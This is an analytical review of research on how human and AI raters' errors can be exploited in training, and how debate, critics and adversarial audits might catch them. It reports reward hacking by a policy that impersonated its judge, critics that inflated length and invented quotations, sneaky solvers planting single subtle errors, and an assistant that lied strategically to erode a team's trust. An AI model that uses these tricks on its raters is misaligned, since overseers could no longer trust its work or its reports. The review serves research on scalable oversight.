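The numbers still need careful interpretation because they measure what correlates with approval, not what causes it. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the users had been asking about something else. A reward model might not learn that distinction and could penalize sustainability even when it is the topic.

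### What pooling removes

Pooling several raters' votes removes some errors without anyone having to identify them. If five raters err independently, each 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three err on the same item:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

The error rate falls from 20% to about 5.8%. If all five err on the same items, it stays at 20%.

Real raters probably fall somewhere between. Suppose all five fail together on 10% of items and err independently on the rest, so that each is wrong on 20% of items overall. Their majority vote is then wrong on about 11% of items. With 25 raters it is wrong on about 10%, so adding twenty people lowers the error rate by only one percentage point.

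Pooling votes can even increase the share of mistakes that get missed. If each rater independently misses a subtle mistake 60% of the time, a majority of five misses it 68% of the time. The confident outputs in Hosking and colleagues' experiment seem to be a case like this, since raters missed most of their errors. Before relying on votes, a developer therefore needs to know which errors its raters share and how often.

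Sharma and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 266 common misconceptions. The raters chose between a persuasive defence of the misconception and an explanation of why it was wrong, and were not allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. This part of the study comes close to an adversarial test, because the researchers told a model to write deceptive arguments and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. It is therefore a partial exception to the claim that bias studies deceive nobody.

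Raters might also share errors because they share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain, for example from distressing material and heavy workloads, may start to favour answers that give immediate, unconditional comfort. They propose looking for signs such as ratings that drift with time on task and judgements that shift together among colleagues at the same vendor.

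In one illustration, strained raters supply 20% of the ratings, and strain raises the chance that a rater picks the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. Overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 percentage points, say from 50% to 53%, however many ratings the developer collects. A reward model that fits this preference exactly gives the comforting answer 0.12 more reward. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. The formula applies to any bias that raters share, and this is one way a weak preference among them can become a strong tendency in the trained model.

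These inputs are made up. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a pilot study, but they don't report measuring any effect of stress or fatigue in a deployed model. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. The pilot would put 200 prompts to three versions of an open model and check whether software can measure the comforting style reliably, but it could not show that strain caused the style. GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used to train that model, so tired people would be an unlikely explanation anyway. A proper test would need AI companies' records of who rated what and how much distressing material each rater had already seen.

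### Answers that nobody has rated yet

All these methods depend on which answers the dataset contains. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that raters express from those that a dataset could measure. If the two answers in every pair are alike in some respect, the ratings contain no information about whether raters care about it. The rater who favors page references would look normal in a dataset without any. Researchers can add a property on purpose, as Hosking and colleagues did with confident wording, but only if someone thinks of it.

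Optimization makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards answers that the original data lacked. In two of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so the researchers had to train a more restrained policy to compare answers of similar length. Length is about the easiest property to anticipate, whereas the adversarial blockers in the simulated running game won with contorted positions that nobody would have thought to list.

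A policy can also exploit several rater weaknesses at once. Suppose five separate features each raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found. If the effects add up as their regression assumes, an answer with all five wins 77% of the time. But raters may rarely have seen all five together, so the true figure could be higher, or lower if the combination puts people off. A search that tries such answers on raters would measure how often they win.

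A more basic gap in automatic discovery is that it leaves out wrong answers that raters accept as right, which are the main target of an adversarial audit. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their method therefore works best on matters of taste and tone.

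A list of rewarded features also doesn't show which of them are faults. Headings, lists and bold text added 19 points in the Arena data, but they may well have made those answers easier to use. Someone has to judge whether the raters' preference for a feature is a mistake, which often requires the same ground truth that an adversarial audit needs. Hosking and colleagues had to check facts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to decide which of the users' claims were valid.

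Defenders of bias studies can reply that a developer can run the discovery more than once. The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method use no ratings. A developer could pair answers from each new version of its policy with the previous version's, get a written list of what had changed, and pay for ratings only on the changes that looked suspicious. If page references began to appear in a third of the answers, they would probably be on the list. This resembles the fix for the Pong agent, where researchers gathered ratings throughout training, but it also explains what the raters are responding to.

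The reply is fairly convincing for errors that ordinary training exploits gradually. The warning comes only after the policy has started to use the trick, but during training a developer can usually correct the ratings and go back to an earlier version. The reply is less convincing for a trick that a policy rarely uses. Each run of the method yields at most 32 features, and even the rarest in the researchers' published examples appeared in about 4% of pairs. Repeating the discovery also doesn't show how bad the answers could get if a policy were trying to mislead, which is what Shlegeris and Greenblatt want to measure.

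## The case for oversight that tolerates unknown errors

Adversarial audits and bias studies look for raters' mistakes, but neither can establish that it has found them all. A developer could instead accept that raters have undiscovered weaknesses and design the oversight pipeline to give good results anyway. Engineers already do this for noisy communication lines. An error-correcting code adds enough redundancy for the receiver to recover a message even if up to a certain number of bits are flipped, regardless of which ones.

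Improving the raters may only delay the exploitation of their errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to the training to prevent it. They add debate, in which one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it before a judge. A rater who would not have noticed a missing step in a proof may still recognize the gap when an opponent points to it.

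Debate can also work with few human judgements. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) models a task as a circuit, a network of simple yes-or-no steps. It proves that the number of bits of the debate a judge must inspect grows no faster than the logarithm of the circuit's size. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles that logarithm. A developer could therefore use expert judges and give them plenty of time. But each verdict depends on a handful of answers, so one wrong answer can decide it.

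### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a form of debate that allows for raters' errors without anyone having to locate them. Irving treats a human rater as a function from questions to distributions over answers:

H : X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. Distributions represent a person's answers because the person may answer the same question differently on different days. If the question is whether a paragraph supports a claim, a rater might say yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1.

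Ideally, a developer would expand every argument and counterargument about a claim and put the small questions at the end of each branch to a rater. That would take far too much work, so the debaters follow a single branch. Even the full process would go wrong if the rater did. Repeating a question deals with random errors, but the process would have to find different questions to avoid systematic ones, which Irving considers a lot to ask.

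Irving instead assumes a limit on how many errors there are, without saying where they are:

Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution that specifies how often each question comes up, and ε is a small number such as 0.01.

One debater, the proponent, argues that a statement is true, and the other, the critic, tries to refute it. The critic can choose any rule R that marks at most an ε-fraction of the questions drawn from μ. Whenever the rater answers a marked question in the debate, the critic can replace that answer with any other.

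If the assumption about raters is true, the critic can mark every question they get wrong and correct the answer, so a false argument that relies on their mistakes fails. The critic may also overwrite right answers, so the proponent of a true statement needs an argument that does not depend on a few of those answers being right. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, the proponent wins exactly when it has an argument that withstands errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

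Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions about a long novel and ε is 1%, so the critic can overwrite 100 answers. The proponent claims that the narrator lied about a journey. If its argument depends on whether one letter is genuine, the critic overwrites that answer and wins. But the proponent wins if 150 separate passages would each prove the lie, because 50 are left after the critic overwrites 100.

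This protection can make the proponent lose even when the claim is true. If only 40 questions bear on the claim, the critic can overwrite the answers to all 40, even though the raters would have answered every question correctly. The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in which an infallible oracle replaces the raters and the debate is about whether one computer program ever stops running. The relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so the critic can overwrite them all, at least if it may choose R after learning which program is under debate.

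The rule R is also too large to write down, because it must include a verdict on every possible question. Irving's workaround is to save a copy of the critic at the start and ask that copy whether to mark each question as it arises, resetting the copy every time. The developer can draw sample questions from μ to check that the copy does not mark too many. But the copy would need to work out much of its strategy in advance, and Irving had no complete solution to this. It is also unclear how much of the result holds for debaters with realistic computing power, because they can only allow for error patterns with reasonably short descriptions.

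### Errors that are rare until someone looks for them

The assumption about ε means little until the developer specifies the distribution μ. One candidate is the natural distribution of questions that people ordinarily face. Another is the induced distribution of questions that reach the raters once training has made the debaters good at winning.

Suppose raters are wrong on 100 of 10,000 natural questions, an error rate of 1%. Training rewards a proponent for steering the argument towards questions where the raters' answers help its case. If 900 of the next 1,000 questions that trained debaters put to the raters come from those 100, with many repeats, the raters will be wrong 90% of the time, even though they are no worse at answering any given question.

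If the critic's allowance is 1% of the questions actually asked, it can correct 10 answers, and 890 stay wrong. If the allowance is 1% of natural questions, the critic can mark all 100 troublesome ones and correct every mistake. But then the developer has to know the natural distribution, and Irving points out that the developer may not. The developer can easily observe the induced distribution by recording what the debaters ask, but has much less reason to expect a low error rate on it.

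Wei Dai also asked how an experiment could establish ε, since many of the questions raters would face have no ground truth to compare their answers with. Irving replied that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers by paying for larger teams with more expertise and more time, and can use those answers to estimate ε if it also knows μ. Otherwise, he said, it can raise ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the developer as much protection as it can get while keeping debate useful, but no evidence that this is enough. If debates about the novel stall whenever ε exceeds 1%, the developer will choose 1%, even if raters are wrong on 3% of questions.

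Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They outline the argument a developer would have to make to show that an AI research assistant trained by debate is safe. One step is to establish a limit on raters' systematic errors, for which they suggest trial debates and comparisons with known answers in mathematics. But people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well, and checking for known biases does not cover unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also do not know how low the error rate would have to be. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

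Buhl and colleagues' plan also tolerates errors after training. The assistant works in a sealed datacentre, on tasks where a few bad answers do little harm. Its training continues while it works. Because nobody knows which errors remain, they assume that each has the worst possible consequences and ask whether the whole arrangement would still be safe.

Some questions may have no clear answer even after they are broken into their smallest parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current protocols assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. If experts disagree about how much weight an experiment deserves, breaking a large question into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier to judge.

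### Debates with human judges

According to AISI, early experiments with people, which Beth Barnes reported from OpenAI in 2020, found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with flaws that were very hard to find. Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity. It relies on saving earlier states of a debater, which is possible with software but not with a person, and later experiments with human debaters have not used it.

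Hidden flaws are harder to deal with. Suppose a dishonest proponent supports a false claim with a chain of 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find the error. The critic knows the chain fails somewhere but can challenge only one step. A critic who chooses at random finds the flaw 1% of the time, and the other 99% of the time the proponent defends a sound step.

A newer method, prover-estimator debate, has the critic estimate the probability that each step is correct instead of naming the flaw. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the critic rates each one 99% likely to be correct, its estimates imply a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, that the whole argument holds. The critic can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is. But at 99.9% per step the figure rises to about 90%, so a tiny change in the estimates can reverse the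 conclusion. According to Buhl and colleagues, the method returns no answer to questions this sensitive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits prover-estimator debate with progress on hidden flaws, but AISI's agenda lists a test with human participants as work still to do.

Most experiments have tested a simpler question, whether a judge does better with two opposing experts than with one. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes the usual design. Debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue before a judge who has not, and they can show the judge certified quotations. Debate is compared with consultancy, a stand-in for RLHF, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

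In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used skilled human debaters and found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in those consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. A judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most wrong verdicts after debates occurred because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, often failing to quote a passage that would have settled the question. Better debaters could avoid that kind of error.

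The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment began with no strong opinions, and the researchers did not test the effect of cognitive biases. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) deliberately recruited people with false beliefs. About half of the 507 participants started with a mistaken view of their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

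Debate clearly helped, but judges were still wrong 42% of the time. The researchers chose obscure topics, and this figure doesn't estimate Irving's ε, which concerns the small questions inside a debate. Even so, it is discouraging for anyone hoping that ε will be 1%.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by making them longer or adding jargon or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right.

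However, Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the new rhetoric. A trained critic could have pointed out the rhetoric, which might have helped. Judges who correctly identified the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Speaking order mattered more than the rewriting. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

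### Making raters' errors rarer

A smaller ε makes every version of this plan easier, because the critic needs less power to overwrite answers. AISI's research agenda treats the problem as mechanism design, which means choosing rules under which imperfect judges produce good results together. It asks whether developers should weight confident ratings more heavily, pool several raters' votes, let raters talk to each other or give them more time.

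Carro and colleagues found that, in their debates, keeping only the verdicts that judges gave with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but meant discarding 72% of the verdicts. When they combined judges into groups, debate raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 43.1% to 62.5%, and that of a confidence-weighted vote from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weighting by confidence therefore added about three points with or without a debate. If confident ratings also count for more in training, a policy could learn to target confidence, because it would get the most reward from tricks that leave raters wrong and certain.

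Judges who talked in small groups after a debate did not become more accurate (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). Results from panels of AI judges suggest one reason. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Pooling votes preserves an error that most of the group shares, and discussion seems to spread it unless the members are different enough to make different mistakes.

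AI critics can help raters find errors they would have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic to comment on computer code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The human reviewers were experienced programmers who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code. The critic also flagged problems in ChatGPT training data that one rater had called flawless. A second rater who read the criticism substantially lowered the score in 24% of these cases. Without criticism, second raters gave similarly low scores to flawless-rated answers only 6% of the time. Part of that difference is probably because the critic picked out the more doubtful answers.

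The critic also invented problems. People working with it invented fewer problems than it did alone, but McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could replace some human biases with new, consistent ones, the kind that damage training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped an AI judge in only three of five pairings. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them.

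### Training with an opponent

These experiments measured how well judges decide, but the danger comes from training a policy on their decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post of the same title, tested debate during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judge was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. They trained a model with greater potential than the judge on competition-style mathematics, using an answer key to measure its progress but not to reward it.

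In ordinary training, the model submitted a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate training, the model played both a proponent, which submitted the solution, and a critic, which argued against it before the judge voted eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the proponent received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers also trained a model directly on the answer key for comparison.

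| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge and the answer key. Later in training, without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the opposing debater, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, this behaviour did not become dominant, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is worth more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall.

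The critic, however, learned to fool the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's bias toward length, and accuracy collapsed. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer fixed this, though it may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. Even with a cap, the critic used capitals and bold type to sway the judge, and it invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Telling it to be an "honest broker" made no difference, because training still rewarded winning. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

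Human raters might respond quite differently. A person would probably notice a solution written as if it came from the judge, but would also get tired and could not vote eight times on every attempt. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's accuracy but had mixed effects on AI judges, which is another reason not to substitute one for the other. The DeepMind experiment is good evidence that an opponent can slow the exploitation of a fixed judge where answers are clearly right or wrong, but it does not measure how often human raters err.

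### The adversary inside the debate

Like the adversarial policy that Shlegeris and Greenblatt propose, the critic in a debate searches for errors that nobody has listed, but the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the work. It also searches the model's current outputs throughout training, so it can respond to new tricks as soon as they appear.

The critic in the DeepMind experiment also served as an accidental audit of the judge. It won with long critiques, which exposed a weakness in the judge that the researchers then addressed with a word limit. They noticed the problem because they had an answer key and could see accuracy collapse. With human raters and no key, a critic that always wins might look like one that keeps finding real mistakes.

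The search also seems to depend on an opponent that keeps learning. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. However, they also cite a study that selected the best of many sampled arguments instead of training the debaters, and improving the critic added little there. It is still unclear how much the critic must learn.

Estimating Irving's ε for the questions that matter also requires an audit. A developer would have to train debaters, collect the questions they put to raters, and give better judges more time to answer a sample. Weak debaters would find fewer of the raters' mistakes, making the estimate of ε too low, so the debaters in the audit should be at least as strong as those the developer plans to train. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to have this kind of role in future, writing the rules of the debate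 and auditing its results while AI judges supply the reward.

Measuring how often raters err is easier than explaining every failure. If raters are wrong on 0.5% of the questions that strong debaters ask, the developer can set ε at 1% without knowing what caused the mistakes. Identifying the causes is still useful. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people are known to misjudge, and each error handled that way leaves more of the critic's allowance for errors nobody has found.

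## Whether an attack trained on a model of people works on people

Auditing raters, or the questions that debaters put to them, takes a well-trained adversary, and training one takes far more attempts than people can judge. Gleave and colleagues needed millions of steps to train their adversaries. At three minutes per answer, even 100,000 judgements would take 5,000 hours.

The practical alternative is to train the attack against a stand-in model, a network fitted to people's responses, and show real raters only the finished attack. The audit's value is then limited by the attack's transfer, meaning how much of its success on the stand-in carries over to people. Transfer may be good if the stand-in predicts people well, but it may still be poor because training selects whatever scores highest on the stand-in, and those scores come partly from the stand-in's own mistakes.

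Suppose, as an invented example, that raters would accept 1,000 different wrong answers at rates that average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the stand-in's predictions of those rates have random errors with the same standard deviation. If the rates and errors both follow bell curves, the answer with the highest prediction will typically have a predicted acceptance rate of about 76%, but raters will accept it only about 53% of the time, so half of its apparent gain over the 30% average is error. If raters accepted all 1,000 answers equally often, the top prediction would still be about 62%, and all of the gain would be error.

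A stand-in can also be too hard to fool. If people have a weakness that the stand-in lacks, no amount of training against the stand-in will reward the adversary for exploiting it, and the audit will pass raters who should have failed.

### Steering people's choices in simple games

The clearest evidence that such an attack can transfer comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They started by recording people playing a game normally. They then trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, to predict every player's next choice. The training minimized

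L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₙₜ(aₙₜ)

Here πₙₜ(aₙₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the choice player n made on turn t, and Θ is the network's parameters. The researchers froze the network, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, and then had new people play against the adversary. In two of the three games, the network continued to process each person's choices during this test so that the adversary could use the network's memory as a summary of the person's play so far.

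In one game, a person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times and sees a smiling or a sad face after each choice. A smile is worth one cent. The adversary tries to get the person to choose one target square as often as possible. Before each turn, it decides which of the squares would pay, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so neither is better overall.

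The researchers fitted the stand-in to data from 484 people in an earlier study and tested the adversary on 157 others. The adversary drew 76.4% of the stand-in's choices to the target and 70% of the people's choices. Relative to a baseline of 50%, which equal rewards might suggest, the effect on people was about three quarters of the predicted effect. The gap may be partly due to differences between the two groups of people, whom the researchers recruited separately.

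In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target steadily at the start. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player rarely saw them. If the player moved away from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, and the adversary used up one of the other square's rewards on the turn when they returned. Nobody had to suspect these habits beforehand for the adversary to exploit them, and supporters of adversarial audits hope the same will be true of raters' habits.

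To pick the best adversary, the researchers compared 18 combinations of training settings at nine points in training, simulating 2,000 games for each combination at each point. This search would have been impractical with live players, because its 324,000 games would have taken more than 10,000 hours at two minutes each, not counting training.

The stand-in had to resemble people for the attack to work. Dezfouli and colleagues also built a stand-in for Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. The adversary trained on that stand-in drew 73.4% of the real algorithm's choices to the target, almost the same as the 73.8% it drew from the stand-in. Against the stand-in for people, it drew only 58.1%. Psychologists have long used models like Q-learning to describe human choice, so this was a reasonable theory of the players, but an adversary that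 relied on it would have lost more than two thirds of its effect.

In another game, which tests self-control, players press a key when a common shape appears and hold back when a rare one does. The researchers trained the adversary against a model of players fitted to data from 770 people. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person playing. The 139 new players who faced it averaged 11.7 errors over 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people slip more often, but kept them spread out, since a cluster would probably have alerted players. The researchers excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result applies to fairly careful players.

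In the last game, which is about trust, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. The adversary played the trustee against human investors, after training on a simulated investor fitted to 232 people who had received random repayments. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings repaid generously at first and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 new players than random repayments had. A different adversary, rewarded for ending with equal earnings, narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

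The attacks transferred in all three games, but written answers are a harder case. The adversary had four moves per turn in the game with two squares and five in the trust game, so ordinary play had covered many of the situations it could create. A 200-word answer can take vastly more forms, and an adversary can easily find one unlike anything in the stand-in's data, where the stand-in's predictions are little better than guesses. Dezfouli and colleagues recognized this danger and limited it by using very small networks. According to *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, none had more than ten units. A network that small could not represent a page of text.

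As a remedy, they also suggest adding people's responses to the attack to the data, refitting the stand-in and training again. They conjecture that this will often converge on the desired behaviour, but did not try it.

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the two-square and self-control games with four-unit networks, which are small enough to inspect. In the two-square game, the attack significantly changed how players responded to going unrewarded, but not how they responded to rewards. For one of the squares, the tendency that players settled into after no reward moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, or from about 44% to 75%. A larger network supported the same manipulation but did not show what had changed. An auditor would want to know what changed, because knowing only that raters accept a bad answer is little help in retraining them.

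George and colleagues also report that a person's baseline pattern predicted how much the attack would shift it, with a correlation of −0.60. If so, a developer could identify vulnerable raters before any attack. But part of the correlation may be an artefact, because people whose baseline is unusually high or low partly by chance tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement, even without an attack.

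### A sneaky solver and hurried checkers

Choosing squares is very different from rating a model's work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI probably ran the closest experiment to the proposed audit, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large language model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. The model earned reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the checker, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced the checker.

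For each problem, the sneaky solver wrote a batch of solutions. Subtracting the batch's average from the checker's score for each one gives V′, which is positive for solutions more convincing than average. The reward was then:

- V′ if the solution was wrong and V′ was positive
- −V′ if the solution was right and V′ was positive
- −1 if V′ was zero or negative

This has the same purpose as Shlegeris and Greenblatt's weighted sum, but it puts being convincing first, because a wrong solution that convinces nobody always loses a point. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting wrongness first. The helpful and sneaky solvers then quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect the checker learned to recognize those styles without getting better at the mathematics.

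In each round of training, the researchers retrained the checker on solutions from earlier rounds and then trained the solver against the new checker. Early sneaky solutions were full of obvious mistakes, and one included an irrelevant discussion of why a boy might sell lemonade. Later ones usually had a single flaw. In a problem about painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon, the solver wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, rounded up to four gallons at $50 each, and split the bill into $100 per person. The only error is in the division, which should give 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75.

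The checker in this experiment was a much weaker stand-in for people than Dezfouli and colleagues' networks were. It learned from an answer key rather than from human judgements. It resembled a hurried rater only in being less capable than the solver, with about a thousandth of the solver's computing power in the main runs. The researchers were surprised that what was hard for the checker also seemed to be hard for people.

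The evidence for that finding is much stronger for helpful solutions than for sneaky ones. In the main test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and the researchers analysed 15,983 judgements. The contractors became faster and more accurate with solutions from later rounds of the helpful solver. They had more trouble with solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. Training against a small checker therefore made solutions easier for people to check, which suggests that some of the same things are difficult for both the checker and the contractors.

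The main test contained no sneaky solutions. People saw those only in an earlier pilot, with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors judged a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but the share fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the decline might mean that the solutions became more deceptive or that the contractors got bored. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" for this reason. It is weak evidence that an attack on a model checker also fools people, and the study does not establish that it does.

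The pilot also included solutions from a model rewarded only for convincing the checker, regardless of correctness. Contractors' accuracy on these did not differ significantly across rounds.

The checker's strength also mattered. With a checker a tenth as large as the one in the main runs, training became unstable and produced solutions that repeated phrases about "useful notations" and turned people's ages into dollars. Any rater would immediately reject these solutions, even if the checker scored them highly. When the checker was as large as the solver, it stopped becoming more robust from round to round. An auditor who attacks a very weak model will probably find tricks that work only on very weak models. Reward models trained to predict what persuades people, and Wen and colleagues' proxy for human graders, are at least fitted to people's judgements.

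### An assistant that plans around trust

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of trust between people and an AI assistant. Seventy-five university students, in 25 teams of three, played 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the players answered individually, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they believed. The team scored the points given to anyone who had answered correctly, and then learned the right answer.

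For ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it tried to lower the team's score. Before answering, it used a model of the players' trust to predict whether lying now would do more damage than answering correctly to protect its reputation. When it lied, if the most accurate player so far was also wrong, it gave that player's answer.

The researchers tried two models of trust. One came from psychology. It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on an agent's record, drawn from the distribution

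trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

where n_s and n_f count right and wrong answers and the weights w_s and w_f determine how much each one matters. If both weights are 1, an assistant with seven right answers and three wrong ones has an average trust of 8/12, or 67%. Two more wrong answers bring that down to 8/14, or 57%. The other model was a small neural network fitted to the teams' own behaviour, using mainly the last five rounds. It predicted how teams it had not seen would divide their points better than the psychological model did.

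The 13 teams that faced the neural-network attack scored significantly lower in the last 15 rounds than in the first ten (p < 0.01). The drop for the 12 teams that faced the psychological attack was not significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05). This agrees with the result from the two-square game, where an adversary did much better with a model fitted to human behavior than with a textbook theory of it.

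But the study compares rounds before and after the attack began, and no team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or a different choice of question difficulty could account for part of the drop. The study also had no assistant that lied equally often at random moments. A team will probably score lower once its assistant starts giving wrong answers, whether or not anyone planned the lies, so it is unclear how much the model of trust contributed. Comparing the attacks with each other avoids the problem of comparing earlier rounds with later ones, but the researchers gave the attacks different goals as well as different models, and one assistant may have lied more.

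Teams gave the assistant's answers fewer and fewer points during the neural-network attack, but only after it had already done damage. They could do this because they learned the correct answer after every round. Raters usually don't find out which of their judgements were wrong, so an attack on them might keep working for longer.

Musaffar and colleagues also replayed the games to language models, which had to divide the points using each player's record and the team's conversation. The models' scores were close to the human teams', and the attacks lowered them as well. The scores of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell the most. An auditor who replaced human raters with a language model would overestimate how vulnerable people are to the attack if the model responded to it more strongly than they do.

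### Images that fool networks and barely move people

Research on images shows that attacks can transfer badly. An adversarial image is a picture with small pixel changes computed to make a neural network mislabel it. The same changes often fool other networks that weren't used to compute them, so researchers have asked whether they also affect people.

Attacks trained on a model of people have a slight effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical copies of a photograph and gave them as long as they liked. In one experiment, the researchers had altered one copy so that networks would classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other so that networks would classify it as a truck, although the photograph contained neither. The researchers then asked people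 which copy looked more like a cat. With the smallest changes, two levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, people chose the copy altered towards the object named in the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people was therefore about 6% as large as the effect on an unfamiliar network. It was real and grew when the researchers made larger changes, but people who saw an altered picture on its own still usually named the object correctly. An auditor who estimated people's mistakes from the network's would have overestimated them by a factor of about 17.

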